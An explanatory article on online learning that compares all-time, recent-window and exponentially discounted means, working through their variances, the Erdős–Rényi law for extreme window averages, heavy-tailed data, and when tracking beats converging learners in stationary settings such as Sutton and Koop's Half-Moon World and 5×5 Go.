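# Recent averages and all-time averages in online learning: i.i.d. samples, moving targets and how much to forget

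## What are the two averages, and what does i.i.d. mean?

Online learning is the study of learners that receive data one observation at a time and revise their estimates after each. A smartwatch that estimates a pulse works this way, and so does a program that learns which advertisement draws the most clicks. Every such learner needs a rule for how much weight to give past observations. Suppose someone flips a coin 10,000 times and writes down 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The average of all 10,000 entries is 0.502, and the average of the last 100 is 0.57. The first is the *all-time mean*, the equally weighted average of every observation so far. The second is the *recent-window mean*, the equally weighted average of the last w observations (here w = 100). Anyone who wants to estimate the chance of heads on flip 10,001 has to choose between the two or blend them, and the right choice depends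 on how the sequence was generated.

### Independent, correlated and drifting sequences

A sequence is *i.i.d.*, short for independent and identically distributed, when every observation comes from the same distribution and the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the others. The standard example is repeated flips of one coin. Even flips of a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time are i.i.d., as long as the probability is 70% on every flip and no flip influences another.

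A sequence is *stationary* if its statistical properties do not depend on the date. For example, the probabilities of the possible patterns in five consecutive observations are the same wherever the five begin. This is a weaker property than i.i.d., because every i.i.d. sequence is stationary, but a stationary sequence may be correlated over time. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence from 350,757 flips for the tendency in its title. If a person always starts a flip from the side that landed up last time, each head therefore makes another head slightly more likely. Suppose the effect were much stronger, so that the coin repeated its last result with probability 0.9, and that the first flip were fair. Every flip would still have a one-half chance of heads, but heads and tails would come in runs averaging ten flips,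 so the last 100 flips would contain only about ten runs.

*Drift* is any change over time, gradual or sudden, in the quantity the learner wants to estimate. If one face of the coin wears down so that the chance of heads climbs evenly from 0.50 to 0.60 over the 10,000 flips, the all-time mean will come out near 0.55 and the mean of the last 100 near 0.60. More flips would not make the all-time mean a better estimate of the current chance of heads, because it is already an accurate estimate of the average chance over the coin's whole history.

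*Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (Nagler, Brock and Palm, 2026) uses a less artificial example, heart rates from a smartwatch's optical sensor. The readings fluctuate because the true heart rate changes with health and activity, and because the sensor adds measurement error. With only one reading at each moment, we have little hope of recovering the true rate without strong assumptions. But an average of the readings does estimate the same average of the true rates, including old ones.

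### One update rule, two kinds of step

A learner does not need to store 10,000 flips to know their average. Write xₙ for the nth observation and mₙ for the mean of the first n. Then

mₙ = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n = (xₙ + (n − 1)mₙ₋₁)/n = mₙ₋₁ + (1/n)(xₙ − mₙ₋₁).

The bracket at the end is the error of the old estimate on the newest observation, so the formula has the shape

new estimate = old estimate + step size × error,

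where the *step size* is the fraction of the latest error by which the learner corrects its estimate. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rule for a learner that estimates the average payout of a slot machine, and the same form recurs throughout their textbook. The learner keeps only the current estimate and the count n. For flips that begin 1, 0, 1, 1 the estimates run 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.75. The first step has size 1 and wipes out whatever starting value the learner had. The 10,000th flip can move the estimate by no more than one part in ten thousand.

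So a step size of 1/n produces the all-time mean. Now fix the step size at a constant a between 0 and 1, and substitute the rule into itself repeatedly:

mₙ = a·xₙ + (1 − a)mₙ₋₁
= a·xₙ + a(1 − a)xₙ₋₁ + a(1 − a)²xₙ₋₂ + … + a(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹x₁ + (1 − a)ⁿm₀.

In the *discounted mean*, also called an exponential moving average, the observation k steps back has weight a(1 − a)ᵏ, so the weights shrink by a fixed factor of 1 − a with each step into the past. With a = 0.01, the newest flip has weight 0.01 and the flip 100 steps earlier has weight of about 0.0037. The weight halves about every 69 flips, using the half-life formula −log 2 / log(1 − a) from *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024).

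The last term of the expansion, (1 − a)ⁿm₀, is the contribution of the starting value m₀. For a = 0.01, that value still has 37% of the total weight after 100 observations and less than 1% after 500. Sutton and Barto point out that this bias decays but never quite disappears. The usual solution is to drop the starting value and rescale the other weights so that they sum to one from the beginning, as *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* does. This is equivalent to using a step size of a/(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ), which Sutton and Barto derive differently in an exercise. For a = 0.01, the step size starts at 1, is 0.105 at the tenth observation, where the all-time mean would use 0.1, and levels off at 0.01. The learner in effect computes an all-time mean while it has little data and gradually shifts to a discounted one.

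The recent-window mean is also simple to update. The learner adds xₙ/w and subtracts xₙ₋w/w, where xₙ₋w is the observation that has just left the window, so it must store each observation until then. Le Roux (2019), in *Anytime Tail Averaging*, notes that this storage grows in proportion to the window and becomes prohibitive when each observation is the full set of parameters of a large neural network. The discounted mean needs the same small amount of memory for any value of a, which Le Roux gives as the reason for its popularity.

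### How noisy each average is

Let the observations be i.i.d. with variance σ², the average squared distance of an observation from its true mean. For a fair coin σ² is 0.25. When a learner multiplies independent observations by weights and adds them up, the variance of the result is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The all-time mean has n weights of 1/n, so its variance is n × σ²/n² = σ²/n. The window gives σ²/w in the same way. For the discounted mean the squared weights form a geometric series,

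a²(1 + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)⁴ + …) = a²/(1 − (1 − a)²) = a/(2 − a),

and the variance is σ²a/(2 − a).

| Estimator | Weight on the observation k steps back | Variance on i.i.d. data | Standard deviation for a fair coin after 10,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-time mean | 1/n | σ²/n | 0.005 |
| Recent-window mean, w = 100 | 1/w if k < w, otherwise 0 | σ²/w | 0.05 |
| Discounted mean, a = 0.01 | a(1 − a)ᵏ | σ²a/(2 − a) | 0.035 |

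The last column shows the square root of the variance, roughly the size of a typical error.

The figure for the discounted mean is the limit its variance approaches as observations accumulate. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990), which studies the discounted mean as a monitor of factory processes, gives the exact variance after n observations as the limit multiplied by 1 − (1 − a)²ⁿ. In an example from the university course notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, with a = 0.25 and σ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.25 after one observation, 0.3125 after two and 0.378 from about the tenth onwards. The low early values are a little deceptive, because a fixed starting value still carries much of the weight, and a fixed value has no variance however wrong it may be.

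Setting a/(2 − a) equal to 1/w gives the window that would be exactly as noisy as the discounted mean:

w = (2 − a)/a.

This is the *effective memory* of the discounted mean. For a = 0.01 it is 1.99/0.01 = 199 observations, and for a = 0.25 it is 7. *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (2015) uses the term "effective number of averaged observations" for this idea. Nagler and colleagues call it an effective sample size and stress that it depends mainly on the smoothing parameter and hardly at all on how much data has gone by. Even after ten million flips, a learner with a = 0.01 has an effective memory of only 199 flips.

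For small a, many people use the shortcut w = 2/a, which gives 200 here. *On the Accuracy and Precision of Moving Averages* (2024) uses it to compare the two estimators fairly at estimating Wi-Fi link quality. On synthetic data with stationary conditions, the measured squared errors followed the formulas closely, falling in inverse proportion to the window length and rising linearly with a. When link conditions vary, variance is only part of the error, because both averages then include readings from earlier conditions.

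The two averages can behave differently even when their noise is equal. Their observations also have the same average age, which is (1 − a)/a steps for the discounted mean and (w − 1)/2 for the window. Both equal 99 when a = 0.01 and w = 199. But the window drops everything older than its limit, while the discounted mean gives those older observations about 13.5% of its weight. Le Roux tested the effect of this tail by training a linear regression with small random steps and averaging the successive parameter estimates, once with a window and once with a discounted mean of equal variance. The two performed alike at an effective memory of 10. At 100 the discounted mean did worse because it still gave weight to the earliest estimates, which were far from the answer, a problem that would not have arisen with i.i.d. data.

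### Why a constant step never settles

The variance of the all-time mean goes to zero as n grows, and that of the discounted mean stops at σ²a/(2 − a). The general theory of such updates goes back to Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, who wanted to find the point at which an unknown function takes a given value when every measurement of the function is noisy. Estimating a mean is a special case. In the form that Sutton and Barto give, a sequence of step sizes a₁, a₂, a₃, … guarantees convergence with probability 1 if

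a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … = ∞ and a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + … < ∞.

(Robbins and Monro themselves wrote the condition on the plain sum in another, equivalent form, and proved that the expected squared error goes to zero, which is a different kind of convergence.)

Both conditions are easy to read off the error of the estimate. Each update multiplies the old error by 1 − aₙ and adds aₙ times the noise in the new observation. If the steps have a finite sum, some of the starting error survives for ever. With step sizes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, exactly half of it does, no matter how much data arrives. The condition on the squares concerns the noise. Write vₙ for the variance of the estimate after n observations. On i.i.d. data

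vₙ = (1 − aₙ)²vₙ₋₁ + aₙ²σ²,

so every observation removes part of the old variance and injects aₙ²σ² of new. A step size of 1/n passes both tests, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. A constant step size passes the test on the plain sum and fails the one on the squares: a² + a² + a² + … is infinite. The injection never gets smaller, and the variance comes to rest where removal and injection balance, at v = (1 − a)²v + a²σ². Solving for v gives σ²a/(2 − a) again.

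The variance of the estimate can shrink to zero on i.i.d. data even when the steps fail the condition on the squares. Steps of 1/√n fail it, for example, and the variance still shrinks to zero, only more slowly than with 1/n. With a constant step the variance stays above zero, because the step never shrinks. For the fair coin and a = 0.01, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.035 after a thousand flips and still 0.035 after ten million, when the standard deviation of the all-time mean is below 0.0002.

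On i.i.d. data, then, the all-time mean is more accurate than the recent average, and its advantage grows with the number of samples. Sutton and Barto nonetheless recommend constant step sizes for most problems in reinforcement learning, where the target moves and an estimate that has settled falls behind. They add that practitioners seldom use step sizes that meet the two conditions, because such sequences often converge very slowly or need a lot of tuning. The right size for a constant step depends on how fast the target moves relative to the noise.

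### Four reasons for a gap

In the coin example, the average is 0.502 over 10,000 flips and 0.57 over the last 100. Sampling noise alone could explain the gap, because the mean of 100 fair flips has a standard deviation of 0.05. The gap would be even less surprising if successive flips were correlated, so that each tended to match the one before. The 100 flips would then carry less information than 100 independent ones, and one long run of heads could raise the recent average without any change in the coin.

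A change in the learner can also open a gap between the recent and all-time averages, though not for the flips, which the learner does not affect. If a learner chooses among several slot machines with fixed odds and averages its own winnings, its recent average rises above its all-time average as it finds the better machines, even though no machine has changed. Sutton and Barto observe that this happens even when the underlying task is stationary and free of noise, because the learner's way of choosing changes as it learns. Similarly, many neural networks keep a running average of each unit's activity, and that activity shifts during training as the network's parameters change, even on fixed data.

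Another possible explanation is drift in the source: the coin has become worn, or a different coin has been used since flip 9,900. Most people choose this explanation when they see 0.57 beside 0.502, and it is the only one of the four in which the coin itself has changed.

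## How far can a recent mean stray when nothing has changed?

The last 100 flips in the coin example belong to both averages. The two are therefore not independent, and the variance of the gap between them is not simply σ²/w + σ²/n. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. Each of the w recent observations has weight 1/w in one average and 1/n in the other, so it adds σ²/(wn) to the covariance. Together they add σ²/n, and the older observations add nothing. Therefore

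variance of the gap = σ²/w + σ²/n − 2σ²/n = σ²(1/w − 1/n).

For a fair coin with w = 100 and n = 10,000, the variance of the difference between the two means is 0.25 × (0.01 − 0.0001) = 0.002475, and the standard deviation is 0.0497, or about 5 percentage points. The gap between 0.57 and 0.502 is 1.4 standard deviations. A fair coin produces a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about 17% of runs.

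Leaving out the covariance would hardly change the result here, but the error is large when the window covers much of the data. With a window of 5,000 flips out of 10,000, the true standard deviation of the difference is 0.005, while treating the averages as independent gives 0.0087. G. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, first published in 1911, derives the correct formula for proportions and advises that a difference of less than about three standard deviations may be pure chance. *t Test for Partly Overlapping Groups* (2009), from the US education statistics agency NCES, makes an equivalent correction for comparing one state's test results with the nation's, since the state's pupils are also in the national sample.

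The same calculation shows that the gap is uncorrelated with the all-time mean, because their covariance is σ²/n − σ²/n = 0. A learner on i.i.d. data therefore gains nothing by moving its all-time mean towards the recent one. A half-and-half blend of the two coin averages has a standard deviation of 0.025, five times that of the all-time mean alone. The shape of the recent average has little effect on this result. Any weights that sum to one give a covariance of σ²/n with the all-time mean, so for a discounted mean with rescaled weights the variance of the gap settles near σ²(a/(2 − a) − 1/n). With a = 0.01, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.035.

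### The most extreme window in a long run

The figure of 5 points applies to a window that someone picks before seeing the flips, such as the last 100. But a learner that reports its recent mean after every flip goes through 9,901 windows of 100 over 10,000 flips, and an observer will tend to remember the oddest one.

Erdős and Rényi (1970), in *On a New Law of Large Numbers*, asked how odd it can be. Their player wins or loses one unit with equal probability in each of N games. Take the average gain over every stretch of w = C log₂N consecutive games, where C is a constant of at least 1, and keep the largest. As N grows, this maximum tends with probability 1 to a fixed number g, the only solution between 0 and 1 of

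1/C = 1 − ((1 + g)/2) log₂(2/(1 + g)) − ((1 − g)/2) log₂(2/(1 − g)).

The equation is easier to read in terms of heads. An average gain of g means a share q = (1 + g)/2 of heads, and the two subtracted terms add up to h(q), the entropy of a coin with that bias (1 bit for a fair coin, less for a bent one). The condition becomes

1 − h(q) = log₂N / w.

For w = 100 and N = 10,000, the right-hand side is 13.29/100 = 0.133, and the solution is q = 0.711. The formula therefore gives about 71% heads in the window with the most heads and, by symmetry, about 29% in the window with the fewest.

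The proof compares the number of windows with the probability that a single window is extreme. By Stirling's approximation for factorials, the chance that w fair flips contain a share q or more of heads, for q above one half, is roughly 2^(−w(1 − h(q))). This is a *large-deviation* probability, the chance that an average differs from its mean by at least a fixed amount, and it falls exponentially with the number of observations. With w = C log₂N, the estimate becomes N^(−C(1 − h(q))).

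If q is above the solution of the equation, this probability is smaller than 1/N by a factor of some power of N. There are fewer than N windows, so the expected number that reach q goes to zero. If q is below the solution, the probability is larger than 1/N by a factor of some power of N. The run can be cut into N/w separate blocks, which are independent because they share no flips. There are fewer blocks than flips by a factor proportional to log N, but this is too small to offset the power of N, so the chance that every block misses q goes to zero very fast. Erdős and Rényi then sum these probabilities over N to get a result about a single endless sequence. *Iterated Ergodic Theorems and Erdős–Rényi law of large numbers* (2025) extends the argument to some sequences that are not quite independent by leaving gaps between the blocks, which makes the blocks nearly independent.

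### Why 10,000 flips usually fall short of 71%

The 71% is a limiting value, and a run of 10,000 flips seldom reaches it. Arratia, Gordon and Waterman (1990), in *The Erdös-Rényi Law in Distribution, for Coin Tossing and Sequence Matching*, needed the distribution of the maximum in a finite run to judge when a close match between two strands of DNA is surprising.

Neighbouring windows share 99 of their 100 flips, so extreme windows come in clumps. Sliding a window with 66 heads along by one position drops a flip that was heads with probability 0.66 and adds one that is heads with probability 0.5, so the count tends to fall by 0.16 per step. A clump therefore contains about 1/0.16 = 6.25 windows with exactly 66 heads. The chance of exactly 66 heads in 100 flips is 0.000458, so we expect 4.5 such windows among 9,901, or 0.73 clumps. The number of clumps approximately follows a Poisson distribution,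 which is standard for counts of rare events, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.73) = 0.48. A fair coin has a slightly better than even chance of producing at least one window with 66 heads or more.

| Heads in 100 flips | Chance in the last 100 | Chance somewhere in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | 2.8% | over 99% |
| 65 or more | 0.18% | 72% |
| 66 or more | 0.09% | 52% |
| 68 or more | 0.02% | 18% |
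| 71 or more | 0.0016% | 2% |

Yule's allowance of three standard deviations is about 15 percentage points here, or 65 heads in 100 flips. That is a sensible limit for the last 100 flips alone. But if someone applied it to every 100-flip window during the run, most fair coins would exceed it at some point, so tests for a real change have to account for repeated checks.

The 1970 formula overshoots because it keeps only the exponential part of the probability. At 71 heads, that part alone gives about one window per run. Stirling's approximation adds a factor of 0.09 and clumping adds a factor of 0.21, which together reduce the expected number to 0.02. The effect of these factors vanishes in the limit, but slowly. With 100 million flips and windows of 200, which keep C the same, the median of the best window is still only 68.5%.

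### The general theorem

Erdős and Rényi proved the same result for i.i.d. variables of almost any kind, provided that the *moment generating function* φ(t), the expected value of e^(tx), is finite for all t in some interval around zero. This condition excludes distributions in which very large values are too common. Measure each observation from its true mean. For a level g above zero (within a range that depends on the distribution), choose C so that

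e^(−1/C) = the minimum over t of φ(t)e^(−gt).

Then the largest mean over C log N consecutive observations tends to g with probability 1, where log is now the natural logarithm. Camargo, Kifer and Zeitouni (2020), in *The Erdős-Rényi law of large numbers for ballistic random walk*, point out that 1/C is the *rate function* I(g) of large-deviation theory. The chance that the mean of w observations exceeds g falls roughly as e^(−wI(g)), which is 1/N when w = C log N.

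For a normal distribution I(g) = g²/(2σ²), so

g = σ√(2 log N / w).

With the coin's σ of 0.5, this gives 0.215 for our run, or 71.5% heads, which is very close to the result from the exact coin formula. Erdős and Rényi explain that, for small g, the level depends on the distribution only through its variance. For larger g the rest of the distribution matters too, and the full relation between C and g identifies the distribution. In principle, someone who saw only the best averages for a range of window lengths in an endless i.i.d. sequence could work out the probability of every value.

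Deheuvels and Devroye (1987), in *Limit Laws of Erdos-Renyi-Shepp Type*, give the leading correction to the limit. The sum over the best window typically falls below wg by about (log w)/(2t*), where t* is the value of t at the minimum above. For our coin the correction is 2.6 heads, about half the actual shortfall. In an endless sequence, however, the best sum will also exceed wg by about (log w)/(2t*) infinitely often.

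### How fast the window must grow

So far the window has grown in proportion to log N. If it grows faster than that, even the most extreme window mean converges to the true mean. For windows that grow faster than log N but clearly more slowly than N, Deheuvels and Devroye give a largest deviation close to σ√(2 log(N/w)/w). With 100 million flips and a window of 10,000, this puts the best window at about 52.1% heads. In a run of 10,000 flips, the formula gives 53.4% for windows of 1,000 and 65% for windows of 100. The latter is closer to the true median of 66% than the 71% from the 1970 formula. A run of finite length has no growth rate, so either formula can be applied to it, and the better-known one is not always more accurate.

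Windows that grow more slowly do not average out the noise at all. Erdős and Rényi showed that if w is at most c log₂N with c below 1, then for all large enough N, some window is all heads. In 10,000 flips, a run of ten heads appears with probability about 99%, and the median length of the longest run is 12. *An Erdős-Révész Type Law for the Length of the Longest Match* (2024) notes that the longest run grows like log₂N.

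These results also apply to a learner that uses only its current window and lengthens it over time. Lanzinger (1998), in *An almost sure limit theorem for moving averages of random variables*, recalls that Shepp proved a version of the theorem for a single moving window in 1964, apparently without Erdős and Rényi knowing of it. If the window contains c log n observations at time n, its mean keeps returning close to the level g and never converges, even though the all-time mean of the same data does.

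### When one observation dominates the window

The variance of the gap is σ²(1/w − 1/n) for every i.i.d. sequence with a finite variance, but the most extreme window depends much more on the tails of the distribution. Suppose an observation exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x ≥ 1. The mean is then 1.5 and the variance 0.75. On average, one observation in 10,000 exceeds 21.5. A single value of that size raises the mean of a ten-observation window by 2, more than seven times the standard deviation of that mean. In a window of 100, it raises the mean by 0.2, or 2.3 standard deviations.

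Mikosch and Račkauskas (2010), in *The limit distribution of the maximum increment of a random walk*, proved a general result for power-law tails like this one. They studied the largest deviation of a window's sum, divided by the square root of the window's length, across all windows of all lengths. As the sample grows, this maximum has the same limiting distribution as the largest single observation. The most extreme window is therefore the result of one value, rather than an unusual number of heads as in the coin example.

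The log N scale fails for such data. In the example, the largest of N observations grows roughly as the cube root of N. In a window of log N observations, that one value adds about 2.3 to the mean when N = 10,000 and about 48 when N is a billion. So the highest window mean has no finite limit as N grows. Lynch (1983), in *Some Comments on the Erdos-Renyi Law and a Theorem of Shepp*, showed that without the condition on the moment generating function, the moving averages have no finite upper limit.

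A recent mean can converge to the true mean if its window grows with the number of observations, n. Lanzinger cites a theorem that the mean of the last n^(1/p) observations converges to the true mean exactly when the pth moment, the expected value of |x|ᵖ, is finite. For p = 2, this means that the mean of the last √n observations (the last 100 when n is 10,000) converges if the variance is finite but not if it is infinite.

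Lanzinger's own theorem concerns tails that are heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. Suppose an observation exceeds x with probability e^(−√x), so that its mean is 2, and the window contains the last (log n)² observations, about 85 when n = 10,000. About one observation in 10,000 exceeds 85, and an observation that large raises the window mean by about 1. Lanzinger proved that, however large n gets, the recent mean keeps returning close to every level from 2 to 3.

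Heavy tails also make the recent mean set new records more often. When the observations are i.i.d. and ties are impossible, the nth is the largest so far with probability 1/n. Godrèche and Luck (2019), in *Records for the moving average of a time series*, found that a moving average of positive observations sets records at the same rate in the long run if the tails are exponential or lighter. With heavier tails the rate is 3/2 times as high for a window of two and 15/8 times as high for a window of three. In a window of two, the average sets a record when a huge observation enters. It sets another at the next step, while the huge observation is still in the window, if the newest observation is larger than the one that just left. This happens half the time, which gives the factor of 3/2. The same reasoning gives a factor of about 11 for a window of 100, so a display of the recent mean may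 show a series of new highs that all come from one observation.

A learner can reduce the spikes by leaving out the largest and smallest values in each window. In the example with probability e^(−√x), dropping the single largest value cuts the spikes from 1 to 1/4, but Lanzinger showed that they disappear only if the number of dropped values grows without limit. Csörgő and Shao (1994), in *A self-normalized Erdos--Rényi type strong law of large numbers*, divided the sum over each window by the sum of x² + 1 over the same window instead of the number of observations, so that a huge value enlarges the divisor even more than the sum. With that change, a law of the Erdős–Rényi type holds for windows of c log N observations whenever the mean exists.

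## Can recent data predict better in a world that never changes?

When the data are i.i.d., using a recent average instead of the all-time average only adds noise. A coin that repeats its last result with probability 0.9 is also stationary, but its flips are correlated. Its recent average therefore strays much further from one half than an independent fair coin's would, and it also helps predict the next flip.

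The standard model of such a sequence is the *first-order autoregression*,

xₙ₊₁ = μ + φ(xₙ − μ) + noise,

where μ is the long-run mean, the noise is independent from step to step, and φ is the correlation between neighbouring observations. Observations k steps apart have correlation φᵏ. The repeating coin has the same pattern of correlations, with φ = 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

To find the variance of a window's mean, add up the covariances between all pairs of its w observations and divide by w². Each observation pairs once with itself, and 2(w − k) pairs lie k steps apart, so

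variance = (σ²/w) × (1 + 2(1 − 1/w)φ + 2(1 − 2/w)φ² + …).

In a long window φᵏ is negligible by the time k is comparable to w, so the fractions 1/w, 2/w and so on hardly matter. The bracket becomes 1 + 2φ/(1 − φ), which gives

variance ≈ (σ²/w) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

At φ = 0.9 the last factor is 19, so a window of 100 observations estimates μ about as precisely as five or six independent observations would. For the repeating coin the factor is 9. The mean of its last 100 flips has a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for a fair coin, so a recent average of 0.57 is ordinary.

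The same inflation applies to the all-time mean, but that variance still shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Anyone who wants to know μ should still average everything. Predicting the next observation is a different task. If a learner uses a discounted mean with step size a as its forecast of xₙ₊₁, the covariances give an expected squared error of

2σ²(1 − φ) / ((2 − a)(1 − φ(1 − a))).

Always predicting the true long-run mean μ gives an error of σ². At φ = 0.9, the discounted mean has an error of 0.92σ² with a = 0.01, 0.55σ² with a = 0.1 and 0.24σ² with a = 0.5. On i.i.d. data, the same step sizes give 1.005σ², 1.05σ² and 1.33σ². The discounted mean predicts better than μ whenever φ is greater than 1/(3 − a), which is about one third for small a.

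### Twenty states and one parameter

*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) gives an example, the Black and White problem, in which this advantage is large. The paper compares *tracking*, in which a learner keeps adapting to recent data, with a *converging learner*, whose updates shrink until it settles on one fixed answer. Koop's master's thesis, *Investigating Experience* (2008), describes the example in full and calls it the Half-Moon World.

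An agent wanders among 20 states, of which ten adjacent ones are black and the other ten white. On each step it either moves to a neighbouring state, with equal probability for each direction, or stays where it is and looks at the colour. It does not know its position. Its task is to predict the probability y that a look will show black, and its whole memory is a single number θ, from which it computes

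y = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

After each look, the agent adds a(s − y) to θ, where s is 1 for black and 0 for white. The loss on a look is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the colour it saw. Step sizes well above 1 make sense here because θ is in log-odds, where 4 corresponds to a probability of 0.98.

Half of all looks show black in the long run, so the best fixed prediction is 0.5, with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per look. Koop tried step sizes from about 0.003 to 64, running each one 30 times for 200,000 steps and averaging the loss over the second half of each run.

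| Chance of looking on each step | Best step size | Loss per look | Typical probability given to the right colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Any (fixed prediction) | – | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The last column converts the loss back into a probability. An agent that looks often rarely moves between looks, so the colour it saw last is usually still the right one. Koop calls this consistency over short periods *temporal coherence*. Tracking gains less as temporal coherence falls, but it still does clearly better when the agent moves four times for every look.

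Very small steps leave θ close to zero, and the loss approaches 0.69. Very large steps do worse than the fixed prediction, which Koop attributes to overconfidence. If a = 64 and θ starts at 0, one black look moves θ to 32, and the agent then gives white a probability of about one in 10¹⁴. Its first look in the white region incurs a loss of 32, about as much as the fixed prediction incurs over 46 looks. Koop adds that an overconfident agent may need many looks to reverse its prediction. By this arithmetic, though, slow recovery is more a problem with moderate steps. With a = 64, that first white look moves θ to −32, whereas with a = 1 an agent that has just seen 50 blacks in a row needs five white looks before it favours white.

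The long-run average is still useful in this world. In a second experiment, Koop kept the step size at 4 and multiplied θ by a constant factor on every step, so that the prediction moved back towards one half the longer the agent went without looking. When the agent looked on only a fifth of its steps, factors between 0.2 and 0.9 lowered the loss. When it looked on four fifths of them, no decay worked best. The best forecast for the autoregression also returns to the average. For k steps ahead it is μ + φᵏ(xₙ − μ), which starts near the latest observation and approaches the long-run mean as k grows. Koop cautions that decay helped partly because θ = 0 happens to be the best fixed answer in this particular world.

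### A specialist against a generalist at Go

The same researchers repeated the comparison on a 5×5 board of Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Their program estimates the chance of winning from a weighted sum of small patterns of stones. Even with millions of weights, such a program could not store a separate value for every position on a full-sized board. Many positions have to share weights on the 5×5 board too.

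Before each game of the contest, the converging player started from new random weights, learned from 250,000 games against itself, and then froze its weights. The tracking player also started each game with random weights, but before every move it played 10,000 practice games against itself from the current position. A 5×5 game is usually decided within 25 moves, so the tracking player usually had less practice in total and never had more. The two players met in 200 games for each set of patterns, and each played Black, who moves first and has the advantage, in half of them.

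| Largest pattern | Number of weights | Tracking player's wins as Black | Wins as White | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 75 | 82% | 43% | 62.5% |
| 2×2 | 1,371 | 90% | 71% | 80.5% |
| 3×3 | 178,518 | 93% | 80% | 86.5% |

With single-stone patterns, the converging player learns that a stone in the centre is valuable, as it is in most games. Koop shows a position in which Black can win only by playing a normally poor move near the corner. The tracking player finds that move because all its practice games start from the current position.

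The tracking player's lead grew as the patterns became more detailed, though it should have shrunk if scarce memory were the whole reason for the player's success. Koop finds this slightly surprising and suggests that both players come close to perfect play with the larger patterns, so a small edge is enough to decide most games. The tracking player learns from simulated futures, which it can generate because it knows the rules of Go, while the agent in the Half-Moon World has only its past looks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that weights tuned to the present situation can beat weights tuned to all situations, but weaker evidence about how recent observations compare with old ones.

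General knowledge, stored in long-term weights, still helped a player that also had short-term weights. Koop reports unpublished tests by David Silver in which a later version of the program played 200 games against GnuGo, a free Go program, at its weakest setting. It won 5% of the games with only long-term weights, 18% with only short-term weights, and 32% with both.

### What takes the advantage away

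Shuffling the record of an agent's looks in the Half-Moon World leaves the all-time mean at one half but makes the record nearly i.i.d., so one look gives almost no information about the next. Tracking then has no pattern to use, and a constant step size makes its predictions less accurate for as long as it runs. Koop tested a nearly equivalent task, in which black and white come up like the flips of a fair coin. The best prediction there is always 0.5, and large step sizes increased the loss.

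A better representation also removes the need to track. An agent that knew the layout of the Half-Moon World could keep a probability for each of the 20 states, spread those probabilities out after every move and revise them after every observation. This is Bayesian inference about a hidden state. It uses a fixed rule with no step size to tune, and no tracker can achieve a lower expected loss.

The repeating coin is a simpler example of the same thing. Suppose the learner records whether each flip repeated the one before. These records are i.i.d. with a 0.9 chance of a repeat, so the best estimate of that chance is the average of all of them. A learner that remembers the last flip and uses this all-time average gets its loss down to 0.33 per flip, compared with 0.69 for always predicting one half. Its prediction still depends on the latest flip, but its estimate of the chance of a repeat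 converges.

So the claim by Sutton and colleagues that tracking can outperform any converging algorithm on a stationary problem applies to learners confined to the same small set of predictions. Koop says this explicitly and describes the Half-Moon task as completely solvable with a large enough representation.

In some cases tracking and inference are the same calculation. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) study a hidden quantity that follows a first-order autoregression and that the learner observes with noise. They note that if a discounted mean has the right step size and the learner rescales it before predicting, it is a steady-state *Kalman filter*, the standard method for inferring a hidden state of this kind. The discounted mean is in effect a one-number summary of where the hidden state probably is.

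### When the hidden state does not fit in memory

Defenders of tracking reply that a learner with limited memory and computing power can't represent the hidden state of a large world. A learner can easily store twenty probabilities, but a robot in a city would need to store far more than its memory could hold. The *big world hypothesis* (Javed and Sutton, 2024) is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment.

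Kumar and colleagues make the argument precise by limiting how much information a learner can carry from one step to the next. Their simplest example, modelled on the one by Sutton and colleagues, is a coin whose chance p of changing sides from one flip to the next is fixed but unknown. An unlimited learner discovers p and eventually does as well as one that knew it from the start. A learner with one bit of memory has no room for an estimate of p. Kumar and colleagues instead have it store the latest flip and predict a repeat or a change according to what the learner's designer expected p to be.

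Suppose the designer thinks there is an 80% chance that p is 0.1 and a 20% chance that it is 0.9. The one-bit learner then always predicts a repeat. It is right 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, or 74% on average, while the unlimited learner approaches 90% in both. The gap of 16 percentage points never closes, and the one-bit learner's memory keeps changing even though the coin does not.

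Strictly speaking, a limited learner can't keep an all-time mean either. Kumar and colleagues point out that the number of possible averages grows with the number of flips, so storing the average takes more and more memory. On a computer, the limit shows up as rounding error. In single-precision arithmetic, an estimate slightly above one half stops changing after about 17 million flips, because a correction of 1/n times the error is then too small to register.

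But coarse memory isn't by itself a reason to prefer recent data. For the noisy autoregression, Kumar and colleagues prove that the best step size doesn't depend on the learner's capacity, so a learner that can store its estimate only roughly should average over the same stretch of the past as one with unlimited precision. A result in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, by Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), also supports this. They assume that the learner knows the equations of the process and may retain B bits of information, on average, about its past observations. For a single hidden quantity, the optimal prediction takes the Kalman filter's estimate, multiplies its distance from the long-run mean by 1 − 4^(−B), and adds some noise. The multiplier is three quarters with one bit and approaches one as B grows, so less memory pulls the prediction towards the long-run mean. The extra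 squared error is 4^(−B) times the variance of the unlimited estimate, so each further bit cuts it to a quarter.

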